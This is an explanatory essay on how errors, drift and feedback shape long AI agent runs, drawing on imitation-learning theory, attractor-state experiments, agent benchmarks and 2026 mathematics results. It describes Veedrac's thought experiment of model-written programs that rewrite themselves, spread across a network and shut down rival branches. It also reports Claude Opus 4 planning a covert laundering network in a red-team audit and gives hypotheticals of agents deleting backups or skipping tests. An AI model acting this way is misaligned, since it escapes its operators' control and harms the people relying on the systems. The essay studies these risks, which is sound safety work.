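ChessFormer plays better chess than the players in its training data. Its moves are ones that those players often chose, or that the network predicts they would choose in a position nobody has recorded. But the players rarely got through a whole game without blundering. A player who blunders on one move in ten will avoid blunders in only about 2% of games in which they make 38 moves, while a model that filters out the blunders can play such a game every time. As with the coin, the result is an unusual run, but here it is a good one.

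The aim, the rules and the kinds of moves are the same for the model as for the people it learned from, and many players on Lichess are rated above 1500. Zhang and colleagues say the effect is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. Similarly, a sharpened agent that does office work with fewer slips than any of its human examples would produce runs unlike theirs, though its strategy could be entirely familiar.

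A loop is closer to a new state, because people almost never write a page that repeats one phrase. It contains no new strategy, and it usually does no more harm than producing a useless answer and wasting computing time, although an agent that repeated a payment would do more damage. The 81 turns of waiting in the simulated office run look similar but may have had a different cause.

Loops are also hard to catch by checking how probable each step is. Duan and colleagues found that a model's uncertainty about its next token dropped almost to zero as a loop began. From then on, the model assigned nearly every token it produced a probability close to 1, so a monitor that flags only improbable tokens would flag fewer in the loop than in ordinary human writing.

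## How does a model act once its own actions have taken it somewhere unfamiliar?

Like a language model caught in a loop, a program that learns to drive by copying people can get itself into situations that its training data rarely contain. Human drivers mostly stay in the middle of the lane, so recordings of them include few examples of getting back from the edge. If the program steers slightly wide on a bend, it has little to copy, so it makes a larger error and ends up further out. Researchers in imitation learning, which trains policies on an expert's demonstrations, call this *compounding error*.

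Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the standard limit on the damage, which Ross and Bagnell had proved in earlier work. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and the copy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert meets. If J is the expected total cost of a run, π* the expert's policy and π̂ the copy, then over a horizon of T steps

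$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The bound grows with the square of the run's length, T, because a longer run has more chances for a first mistake and more steps left after it. At each step, the copy has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake. In the worst case, it never recovers and incurs the maximum loss of 1 on every remaining step. The expected total loss is then about εT²/2, so a run ten times as long can have a hundred times the loss. The bound must assume this worst case because ε measures the copy's error rate only in situations the expert reaches.

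In some tasks, one mistake does lead to many more. For example, a policy might have to keep writing the same digit, 0 or 1, while seeing only the last digit on the page. In training, where the last digit is always correct, it writes the wrong one 0.1% of the time. When it runs on its own output, it keeps copying a wrong digit until another slip corrects it. By a formula that Ross and colleagues quote for a problem of this kind, it writes an average of 4.7 wrong digits in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000. Nearly all of them are copies of the digit before.

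Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It trains a policy on the demonstrations and lets the policy act. The expert then labels each situation the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken there. The algorithm adds these corrections to the data, trains again, and repeats. The error rate ε now refers to situations that the policy itself gets into, and the bound becomes

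$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

plus a small constant. Here u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only linearly with the horizon. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the growth is quadratic again. An agent that deletes the only copy of a database is in that position, however many corrections it has learned from.

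### How fast do errors grow?

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that learning from recordings alone can often avoid the quadratic growth in error that many researchers had thought unavoidable. The paper analysed plain behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to recorded actions, using the logarithmic loss that is also common in training language models.

The reasoning is simplest for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. A candidate policy that departs from the expert at least once in a fraction δ of runs has a (1 − δ)ⁿ chance of matching all n recorded runs from start to finish. With a million candidates and 10,000 recordings, any policy that matches every recording almost certainly departs from the expert in fewer than 0.2% of runs. This calculation doesn't depend on the length of a run. A real network has far more than a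 million possible settings and needs more data, but run length still doesn't enter the calculation directly.

This is compatible with the older bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues ask instead how many complete recordings a policy needs, and a long recording gives a bad policy more opportunities to reveal itself. Their result has conditions:

- The set of candidates has to include the expert's policy.
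- The same network has to serve at every step. A separate policy for each step multiplies the number of candidates and brings the horizon back in.
- The total reward for a run has to stay within a fixed range. If it can grow with the length of the run, so does the shortfall, but only linearly.

If the expert acts partly at random and rewards accumulate, the copy's shortfall can again grow with the square of the horizon, unless mistakes are recoverable in roughly DAgger's sense. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not increase with the horizon. Small text-generation experiments gave a similar but less clear result. The recordings also have to be as long as the runs.

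Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion for robots, whose actions are quantities such as a steering angle. Even in stable systems, where small disturbances die away by themselves, a model trained to copy an expert can have an error in use that exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps in the task. This applies when the model responds smoothly and predictably to its situation, cannot practise, and has no knowledge of how the system responds to its actions.

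The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. A learner cannot tell from the recordings which system they came from. Each expert keeps its own system steady but would destabilise the other, so a learner that imitates well will destabilise one of them. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate the experts poorly. In a simulation of such a system, sending random commands or no commands led to smaller final errors than every learned policy.

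The two papers differ mainly because a copy can match the expert's choice among discrete options exactly, but its steering angle will always be slightly off. Every candidate then departs from the expert at every step, so counting exact matches no longer works. Simchowitz and colleagues also find that, in stable systems, a robot can get around their result by committing to several actions at a time, using a more complex kind of policy such as a diffusion model, or learning from more varied demonstrations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops the first and last of these remedies. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns only by watching the expert avoids exponential growth in error.

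Language-model agents choose among discrete tokens, so Foster's result is the more relevant one. But it assumes that the expert used only information the copy also sees, and people at work often act on knowledge that isn't in any recording.

### A model's own actions as false evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside. The records contain "box 1, prize" and "box 2, prize" equally often, and never a frog.

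The model learns these records perfectly. It assigns each box a 50% probability of being opened and, once somebody has opened one, assigns a probability of 100% to a prize. These predictions are correct when the expert chooses. When the model chooses, it opens each box half the time and still assigns a probability of 100% to a prize, but half its runs end with a frog.

This may be the simplest case of ordinary actions leading to a new state. The copy is exact, and each choice has a probability of 50%, yet half the runs end in a situation that the data never contain. In the formula for P(τ), the discrepancy is in the environment's factor. The boxes work as before, but the model's choices, unlike the expert's, do not depend on where the prize is.

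Writing θ for the location of the prize, a for the action and o for what the box contains, the two ways of updating on a run are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The upper line is correct when the model watches an expert, because the expert's choice reveals something about θ. The lower line treats the action as an intervention, written do(a), and drops the factor that counts the action as evidence about θ, because a choice made without knowing θ reveals nothing about it. The model then correctly expects a prize half the time. Ortega and colleagues also imagine a fast-food assistant that announces cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that the menu is tacos, and announces cheeseburgers again when the customer next asks.

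The hidden variable can also be the kind of person acting. Suppose a model has learned from an office where 90% of workers are careful and skip a test 5% of the time, while 10% are careless and skip it 60% of the time. At the start of a run, the chance of a skip is 10.5%. After one skip, the probability that the worker is careless rises from 10% to 57%, and the chance of another skip rises to 36%. After two skips, the chance of a third is 57%.

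A perfect copy would still produce the same mixture of runs as the office. But if something other than carelessness causes the first skip, such as a crashed test program or a small error in the copy, the model then continues as a careless worker would, even though no careless worker was involved.

The effect is smaller when the model has clear information about the hidden variable. If instructions made the chance of carelessness one in a thousand, one skip would raise the chance of another only from 5.1% to 5.7%. Ortega and colleagues note that the delusion matters less when observations are rich enough to identify the task. They also show that training can teach a model to treat its actions as interventions, if the error signal is based on what the expert would have done.

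### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how language models respond to their own mistakes, using a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, it is given one word and adds that word's number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model correctly updates its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

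All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, which has 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half its runs by turn 15. Accuracy per turn declined as the runs went on. If it had stayed at p, half the runs would still have been flawless after ln 0.5/ln p turns, which is 69 turns at 99% accuracy.

Either longer inputs or the errors in them could explain this decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories in which a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect. Smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone hurt them. But the more errors the history contained, the less accurate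 the models became, including the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. Because they set the error rate, the experiment is good evidence that past mistakes cause new ones, and that size alone doesn't prevent this.

Qwen3 models that reason before each answer were about as accurate after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may orient these models towards success rather than a plausible continuation of the text, and the software removes their earlier reasoning from the history, so they work out each turn afresh. Ordinary models were still less accurate after wrong answers, even when asked to write out their steps.

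Other remedies had mixed results. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals helped Gemma 3 at first but made it reach its input limit sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made errors in the check itself. Hiding all but the most recent turns worked well, but this task requires only the latest total. Hiding turns would cause new problems for an agent that needs to remember which files it has already changed.

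It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters in real work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar had occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text). They had no controlled comparison, and an agent that repeats a mistake because the task is too hard for it would look much the same. Failures in long business simulations are hard to interpret for the same reason.

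An agent's mistakes also change the system it works in. *State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, proposes that agents can move a system into risky states, which then make further risky actions more likely. An experiment modelled on traffic monitoring showed that this can happen with current agents.

Short tests could miss how much an agent's own actions raise its rate of risky behavior. Suppose an agent takes a risky action in 1% of steps under normal conditions and in 20% under dangerous ones. Each risky action under normal conditions makes them dangerous, and dangerous conditions have a 10% chance of ending at each step. Over a long run, conditions are dangerous about 9% of the time and 2.7% of the agent's actions are risky, nearly three times the rate that testing single actions under normal conditions would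 show. These figures are invented, and one simulated setting can't establish how strong the effect is elsewhere.

### Drift with little or no task

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of 50 steps, with a fresh copy of a language model at each step receiving only the previous text. They used six models and 20 starting texts, and told the models to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length at each step to see how the text changed.

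To find out where a chain was heading, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its initial one:

$$x_{\text{final}} = I + s\,x_{\text{initial}}$$

If s lies between −1 and 1, repeating the chain leads towards the value I/(1 − s), whatever the starting text. This value is called an attractor, and its strength is 1 − |s|. At a strength of 0.9, a text ends the 50 steps only a tenth as far from the attractor as it began. Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition.

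The attractors were strongest when the instructions gave the models the most freedom, so "continue" produced more drift than "rephrase". Testing a single step could be misleading. When the models were told to take inspiration from the text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step, but Llama's was much less toxic after nine. Of the four properties, toxicity had the strongest attractor, but it lay close to zero, so that drift was harmless. All six models are now old, and a chain of fresh copies differs from one agent with a long memory, but the experiment shows that small biases at each step can accumulate in a consistent direction.

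When two copies of a model talk to each other, there is even less to keep the conversation from drifting. In May 2025, Anthropic described such conversations in its system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's capabilities and risks. When the models were given instructions such as "You have complete freedom", 90% to 100% of conversations soon turned to consciousness or the models' own existence. The models then thanked each other lavishly, and by turn 30 most conversations included talk of cosmic unity, Sanskrit phrases, emoji or blank space. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said that it had not trained the model to behave this way.

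In *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (June 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander compares these conversations to chains of AI-generated pictures that end in racial caricature. In this kind of explanation, each copy slightly exaggerates a tendency in the other's last message. If every message strengthened a tendency by 10%, the tendency would be about 17 times as strong after 30 messages, even though no single message would seem much stranger than the one before it.

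Later models tended to reach different end states. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers 200 conversations for each of several models. The bliss state appeared in 32% of conversations for Claude Opus 4.1 and in none for models from the 4.5 generation on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 instead tended to finish by exchanging single emoji, in 66% and 57% of conversations respectively. For Mythos Preview, 55% of conversations ended in coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation would not end. The particular end state evidently depends on details of training, but the tendency to reach some recognisable end state seems to persist more across models.

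*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports the same tendency in models from different companies. The study ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics and converted each message into a list of numbers representing its content and style. When a model debated a copy of itself, the numbers for its final messages fell into a region characteristic of that model. Each model still had its own region when neither side had a position to defend.

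When different models debated, their final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than in debates between copies, but one model often influenced the other more. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least and drew its partners into commenting on the conversation itself. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften whichever position they had to defend, but Grok kept to a strong one, so the models' opinions did not simply become more extreme.

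### Recovery

Models can also get back on course. In the running-total task, for example, Qwen3's reasoning models withstood a worse history than most agents would ever produce. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos Preview corrected itself more sharply than earlier Claude models. When a helper agent gave it false information, Mythos Preview worked out why and fixed the cause instead of just trying again. Testers who knew the earlier models said those models would acknowledge such a pattern and then immediately repeat it.

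These are anecdotes from users inside the company, and the same system card includes a negative one. Engineers who run Anthropic's production systems reported that Mythos Preview often mistakes correlation for causation and cannot change course when it needs to consider another hypothesis. A model may therefore recover well from a mistake it can recognise but poorly from a wrong theory that still appears to fit the evidence.

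Letting a model end a conversation can also prevent drift. When Anthropic gave two copies of Claude Opus 4 this option, they stopped after about seven turns, usually before reaching the spiritual bliss state. Claude had described transcripts of that state as joyous and said such conversations should continue. If it had been trying to reach that state, it would presumably have stayed longer.

### Somewhere strategic, or only somewhere odd?

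The end states in these experiments are mostly wrong sums, bland stories and strings of emoji. These can be new to the model, since people seldom send each other thousands of spiral emoji, but none of them resembles a plan. Anthropic noticed that models sometimes began a free conversation by inventing a small project, though the project faded within a few turns.

This is only weak reassurance about an agent with a job to do. The running-total task has no strategy to discover, and the retelling chains and free conversations set no goal that a strategy could serve. Drift might still lead to purposeful behaviour if the model infers from the record what kind of person is acting. A model that continues the record of a careless worker will skip tests, but one that continues the record of a swindler could deceive people consistently, even in an unfamiliar state, because its training data contain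 many stories about swindlers. The experiments on sums and retelling did not test for this.

The bliss state sometimes appeared even when Claude Opus 4 had a task. In Anthropic's automated safety tests, some of which gave the model harmful roles, the state appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one interaction, where an auditor program was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, Claude began by planning a covert network with cryptocurrency laundering and dead drops. By the end, it had abandoned the plan and was writing Buddhist-style verse about a gateless gate.

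## What does feedback from tools and the world add?

Feedback can push a long series of actions in one direction. A walker who takes 10,000 one-metre steps, each left or right with equal probability, typically ends about 100 metres from the start, because most of the steps cancel out. A walker who goes right 55% of the time ends about 1,000 metres to the right. Each of the second walker's steps is ordinary for the first walker, who goes each way half the time, but the first walker would get that far to the right only about once in 10²³ attempts. After a million steps, the first walker is typically about 1,000 metres from the start and the second about 100,000.

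By the chain rule, the bias adds only 0.005 nats per step, but this comes to 50 nats over the 10,000 steps. Weak feedback is enough to produce this bias. Suppose the first walker still tries both directions equally often but, after checking a compass, takes back two of every eleven steps to the left. Then 55% of the remaining steps go right.

Now suppose a lock has 20 stages, each with ten equally ordinary options, and only one option per stage is right. An agent that picks once at each stage and learns the result only at the end succeeds, on average, once in 10²⁰ runs. If it learns after each pick whether it was right and can try again, it needs an average of ten tries per stage, or about 200 in all. If it also remembers which options have failed, it needs about 110. Every choice is ordinary, and the direction comes entirely from the feedback. Misleading feedback would take an equally persistent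 agent to the wrong place just as reliably.

The number of tries needed depends heavily on how often feedback comes. A lock that gives feedback only after every second stage takes about 1,000 tries per pair of stages, while one that gives it after every fifth stage takes about 400,000 tries per group of five.

This is consistent with the earlier result that an exact copy of the base policy has the same distribution over runs. People also try again when something fails, but they eventually give up. Someone who stops after 50 tries and doesn't keep track of failed options will open the 20-stage lock about once in 42 million runs. An agent that differs only in continuing for up to 400 tries will open it more than 99.9% of the time.

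### A text predictor that runs its own suggestions

Veedrac (2022) takes this idea much further in a thought experiment, *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*. It begins with a text predictor that has no wants, keeps no memory between uses, and can do the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought at a time. A user asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each one, and run whatever code came back.

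To write this, the model only has to recognise that language models can write simple programs, and that a helpful expert would know this and use it. It does not need to want to become an agent.

In the story the user doesn't run the program, but Veedrac describes what might happen if they did. The code might crash, or it might place a flood of orders. Or one copy of the model might notice from its prompt that the programs are poorly coordinated, and suggest measuring the time left and passing the figure on to later copies. To do this, another copy has to rewrite the program that called it. From then on, the programs can reorganise themselves, and they multiply and spread to other computers on the network. One branch starts saving its results in a database, which makes it better coordinated than the others, and it shuts them down.

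By this stage, the whole system acts like an agent with a goal, although the model inside it is no more capable than before. Feedback makes this possible, because each output becomes part of a later input and the computer's results determine which branches continue. In the essay's title, the tiger is optimality, meaning skill at finding answers that work. Agents are its teeth because they are an effective tool that such skill tends to find.

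Readers challenged several steps in this story. The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought it read more like a story than an argument, which seems fair, because the essay gives no probabilities. If the story needed ten lucky turns and each had an even chance, it would have about a one in a thousand chance of coming true. Veedrac's partial answer is that only one branch has to survive. With a thousand independent branches, there would be about a 62% chance that at least one got through all ten turns. But the branches all use the same model, often with similar prompts, so a mistake that stops one may well stop the rest.

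Another reader, DPiepgrass, asked why a model with no conception of itself would notice that it was part of a badly coordinated agent. Veedrac replied that the prompt could describe the system and its goal, and that a sensible continuation would include plans for coordinating the parts. This reply has held up well, since developers now routinely tell agents what system they belong to and which other agents they can call.

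The commenter nick lacombe pointed out that the model must still be smart enough to combine all the outputs into something coherent, and Veedrac agreed. This may be the most important condition. The essay notes that code accumulates errors, and the running-total experiments showed that a model's past mistakes can cause new ones, so feedback helps only if it removes errors faster than the system adds them.

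Even a system that works need not be harmful. Eli Tyre, another commenter, observed that most outputs are benign even when extremely optimised. A measurement of a piece of wood to the nearest atom, for example, is only a number on paper. Tyre thought the danger lay in the process of optimising. Veedrac thought the danger depended more on how much freedom the task allows, because a search for the best number has far fewer options to explore than a search for the best way to get paperclips.

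The story ends safely only because the user declines to run the code. Kronopath doubted that everyone would be so careful, and linked to a tool that already let people control a computer's terminal through GPT-3. Agents now routinely run code they have written, and developers deliberately build systems in which thousands of copies work together. Only the story's unplanned swarm of programs is still hypothetical.

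### An early case in Minecraft

In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) showed that feedback could extend what a model achieved without changing the model itself. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools from them. GPT-4 proposed a task suited to its current situation, wrote a program to carry it out, and received the game's messages and any program errors. A separate call to GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete. If it wasn't, the agent revised the program, moving on to another task after four unsuccessful rounds. Programs that worked went into a library of skills for later programs to build on.

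In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as earlier agents, and travelled 2.3 times as far. It was the only agent in the comparison to reach diamond tools. Removing the step that judged whether a task was complete cut the number of items found by 73%, which is good evidence that feedback was responsible for much of its range. But replacing GPT-4's choice of tasks with a random one cut the number by 93%, so choosing good tasks mattered at least as much.

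Voyager's strategy was probably already in GPT-4's training data. Minecraft players normally progress from wood to stone, iron and diamond, and the data very likely included online guides that describe this at length. The agent reached a long series of states without human help, but it followed a route that many people had already taken.

### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a better test of whether feedback can lead to something new, because experts know which problems are unsolved. Its feedback is also unusually reliable. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer checks every step and rejects any that doesn't follow from the ones before.

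On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof has about 17 million lines. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written.

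In such a run, as with the lock, the computer can accept or reject each small piece. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the check independently. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files passed, and that a second, separately written checker accepted the 1,484,729 declarations on which the main theorems depend.

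A checker can still confirm a proof of the wrong statement. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities therefore used two independent tools to compare the theorem Alpöge had proved with a version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, and the two statements matched.

An earlier attempt shows how much failure can come before a success. In Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a research version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but improved a related result. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the function's relevant zeros lie where the hypothesis predicts, and Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%. All 650 ideas from its first session had failed. In the second session, it coordinated about 60 helper agents and ran 2,400 shell commands.

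OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, used feedback between agents on a much larger scale. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) summarises the company's account. Roughly 10,000 agents in the successful group worked for 88 hours to produce a proposed solution, and writing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. Different groups tried different versions of the problem. An intermediate result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, went back into the search, much as solving one stage of the lock lets an agent start on the next.

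### How much came from people, and how much from training?

Alpöge guided Claude as it worked toward a proof. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, says the work took months of extensive human guidance and that current AI could not have done it alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a shorter timeline of 41 days, starting from an OpenAI result on 6 October. Alpöge reports combining two ideas from a simpler setting and finding the right counterpart for the full problem, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

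People may also have contributed to the Navier–Stokes result less obviously. Shepherd notes that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on a rival proof with Alpöge, has questioned whether their private sessions with an OpenAI tool informed the company's work.

OpenAI's October release is a better case of a model working without guidance. The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. Most results took an average of about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful subscription. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model mostly received one prompt per problem. People still chose the problems, and the number of published groups equals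 about 9% of the number of problems tried, so selection also shaped what the public saw.

Not all of these results had passed a mechanical check. The Xena Project, in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), found that about 45% of the papers came with proof code a computer could check. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error (reported by Retraction Watch in October), which is the kind of mistake a proof checker is good at catching.

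What reinforcement learning contributes is harder to estimate. Current models have practised on many problems with checkable answers, so a great deal of feedback has already shaped their policies before a run begins. A step that is ordinary for such a model might be very rare for one that has only learned to predict human text. None of these accounts compares the two kinds of model.

Nobody has measured how ordinary each step was, either. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) covers researchers' objections to OpenAI keeping the model closed. Without access to it, outsiders cannot calculate the probability it assigned to each step. Alpöge said one of Claude's suggestions was enough to make mathematicians fall out of their chairs. The proof uses a chain of copies of a known construction called a theta lift, and Claude suggested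 that the chain's length be the square root of the length of the sum being studied. For a sum of a million terms, that means a chain of 1,000 copies. An expert's surprise doesn't measure the probability a model assigns, so Claude may also have assigned this idea a low probability, or the idea may have followed naturally from what was already in the conversation.

The outcome of the Riemann work is certainly new, but it is less clear how new the strategy is. Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Williams thinks the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to know whether it contains either. Alpöge calls it a descendant of an existing argument, and Rubinstein's guide includes a census of the published results the proof uses. Perhaps most of the pieces were familiar and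 their combination was new, as the claim about ordinary steps would predict. No one has yet measured the steps, so this is a guess.

Very few people foresaw the outcome. In a forecast Mowshowitz describes, Claude gave such an effort a 0.05% chance of working within 40 days and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Knowing what a model tends to do at each step evidently doesn't make it easy to predict where a long run with good feedback will end.

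### Feedback cannot select what the agent never proposes

If an agent proposes the right option with probability p, it needs an average of 1/p tries to find it. In the 20-stage lock, suppose the right option at one stage has a probability of one in a billion instead of one in ten. The other 19 stages still take about 190 tries in total, but that one takes about a billion. If the agent never proposes the right option at any one of the stages, it can't open the lock, however much feedback it gets.

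Splitting a task into smaller parts can get around this limit. In the original lock, an agent will effectively never propose all 20 correct choices at once, but it can easily find them one stage at a time. The limit therefore applies to the largest jump an agent must make between one useful piece of feedback and the next.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning has the same limit. Developers let a model attempt many problems and reinforce the attempts that succeed, so a model that never succeeds gives them nothing to reinforce. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after this training. They gave each model k attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. With a chance p of success per attempt, the probability of solving it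 is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the untrained base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. Given enough attempts, the base models could also solve nearly every problem that the trained models could. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly made successful lines of reasoning more frequent, and had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

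An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on a single attempt. Training makes it solve eight of them every time and the other two never, so its single-attempt score rises from 5% to 80%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves all ten almost every time, while the trained model still solves only eight.

Karan and Du's work on sharpening whole runs supports this interpretation. Their sampling method, which involves no training, let base models nearly match, and sometimes beat, trained ones on several benchmarks.

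The first major objection concerns lucky guesses. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest that researchers often use for these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer to a given problem 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted a correct answer only if another model also judged the reasoning correct. On this measure, the trained model kept its lead even with many attempts. The objection is weaker for programming problems, because a random guess almost never passes the tests, and Yue and colleagues had found their pattern there too.

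Other researchers argued that the training had been too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide variety of tasks, and it learned to solve some that the starting model had failed at every attempt. But in *The Invisible Leash* (2025), Wu, Xuan and colleagues found that such training more often made a model lose correct answers the base model could reach than gain new ones.

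Two experiments with more carefully designed tasks suggest how a model can get beyond its starting range. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model invented operations on strings of text. Reinforcement learning on pairs of operations then let it carry out longer chains than any it had practised, whereas reinforcement learning on single operations did not. The model already knew each operation and learned how to combine them.

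In *DELTA-Code*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used programming problems that the starting model practically never solved. Rewarding only complete solutions would have provided almost no feedback, so they first gave partial credit for each test a program passed and only later required a full solution. After a long period with hardly any complete successes, the model quite suddenly learned to solve nearly all of the problems in one family. As in the lock example, feedback at intermediate stages let the model reach a solution it would not have proposed whole.

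Most of these experiments used small models, and the mathematical results of 2026 don't settle the dispute, since nobody has published how often the corresponding base models would find the same proofs. The dispute may also matter less for an agent's safety than it seems. Suppose a base model deletes a company's backups in one run out of a million, and training rewards the deletion because it lets the agent finish faster. Yue and colleagues could correctly say that training had added nothing the base model couldn't already do. But a developer who tested the base model on 1,000 runs would have a 99.9% chance of missing the deletion, and the trained agent might do it every time.

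## Do long agent runs arrive at new strategies, or do they break down?

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake will complete 100 steps in about 37% of its runs (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). It will complete 2,347 steps, the median run length in SWE-Marathon, in about one of every 18 billion runs. Optimists can therefore reply that long runs tend to break down. More steps give small tendencies more time to add up, but they also give the agent more chances to ruin whatever it was heading towards.

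Completion rates are much higher if the agent can recover from its mistakes. If it repairs nine mistakes out of ten, it makes lasting mistakes in only 0.1% of steps, and completes 90% of the 100-step runs and about 10% of the 2,347-step runs. If it repairs 99 out of 100, it completes 79% of the longer runs. The optimist's reply therefore depends on how often real agents fail and recover.

### A half-life for agents

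METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives agents tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes.

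Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation of METR's results: an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. To succeed 80% of the time, it needs tasks about a third as long as its horizon, and to succeed 99% of the time, about a seventieth. Ord took the reasonable fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

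The fit was only rough. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate predicts a factor of about three. People also did much better on long tasks than a constant rate would allow. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so at 12 hours, or eight half-lives, their success rate should have been 0.4%. It was still above 20%. (Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%, apparently by halving the success rate each time the length doubles instead of every 1.5 hours.)

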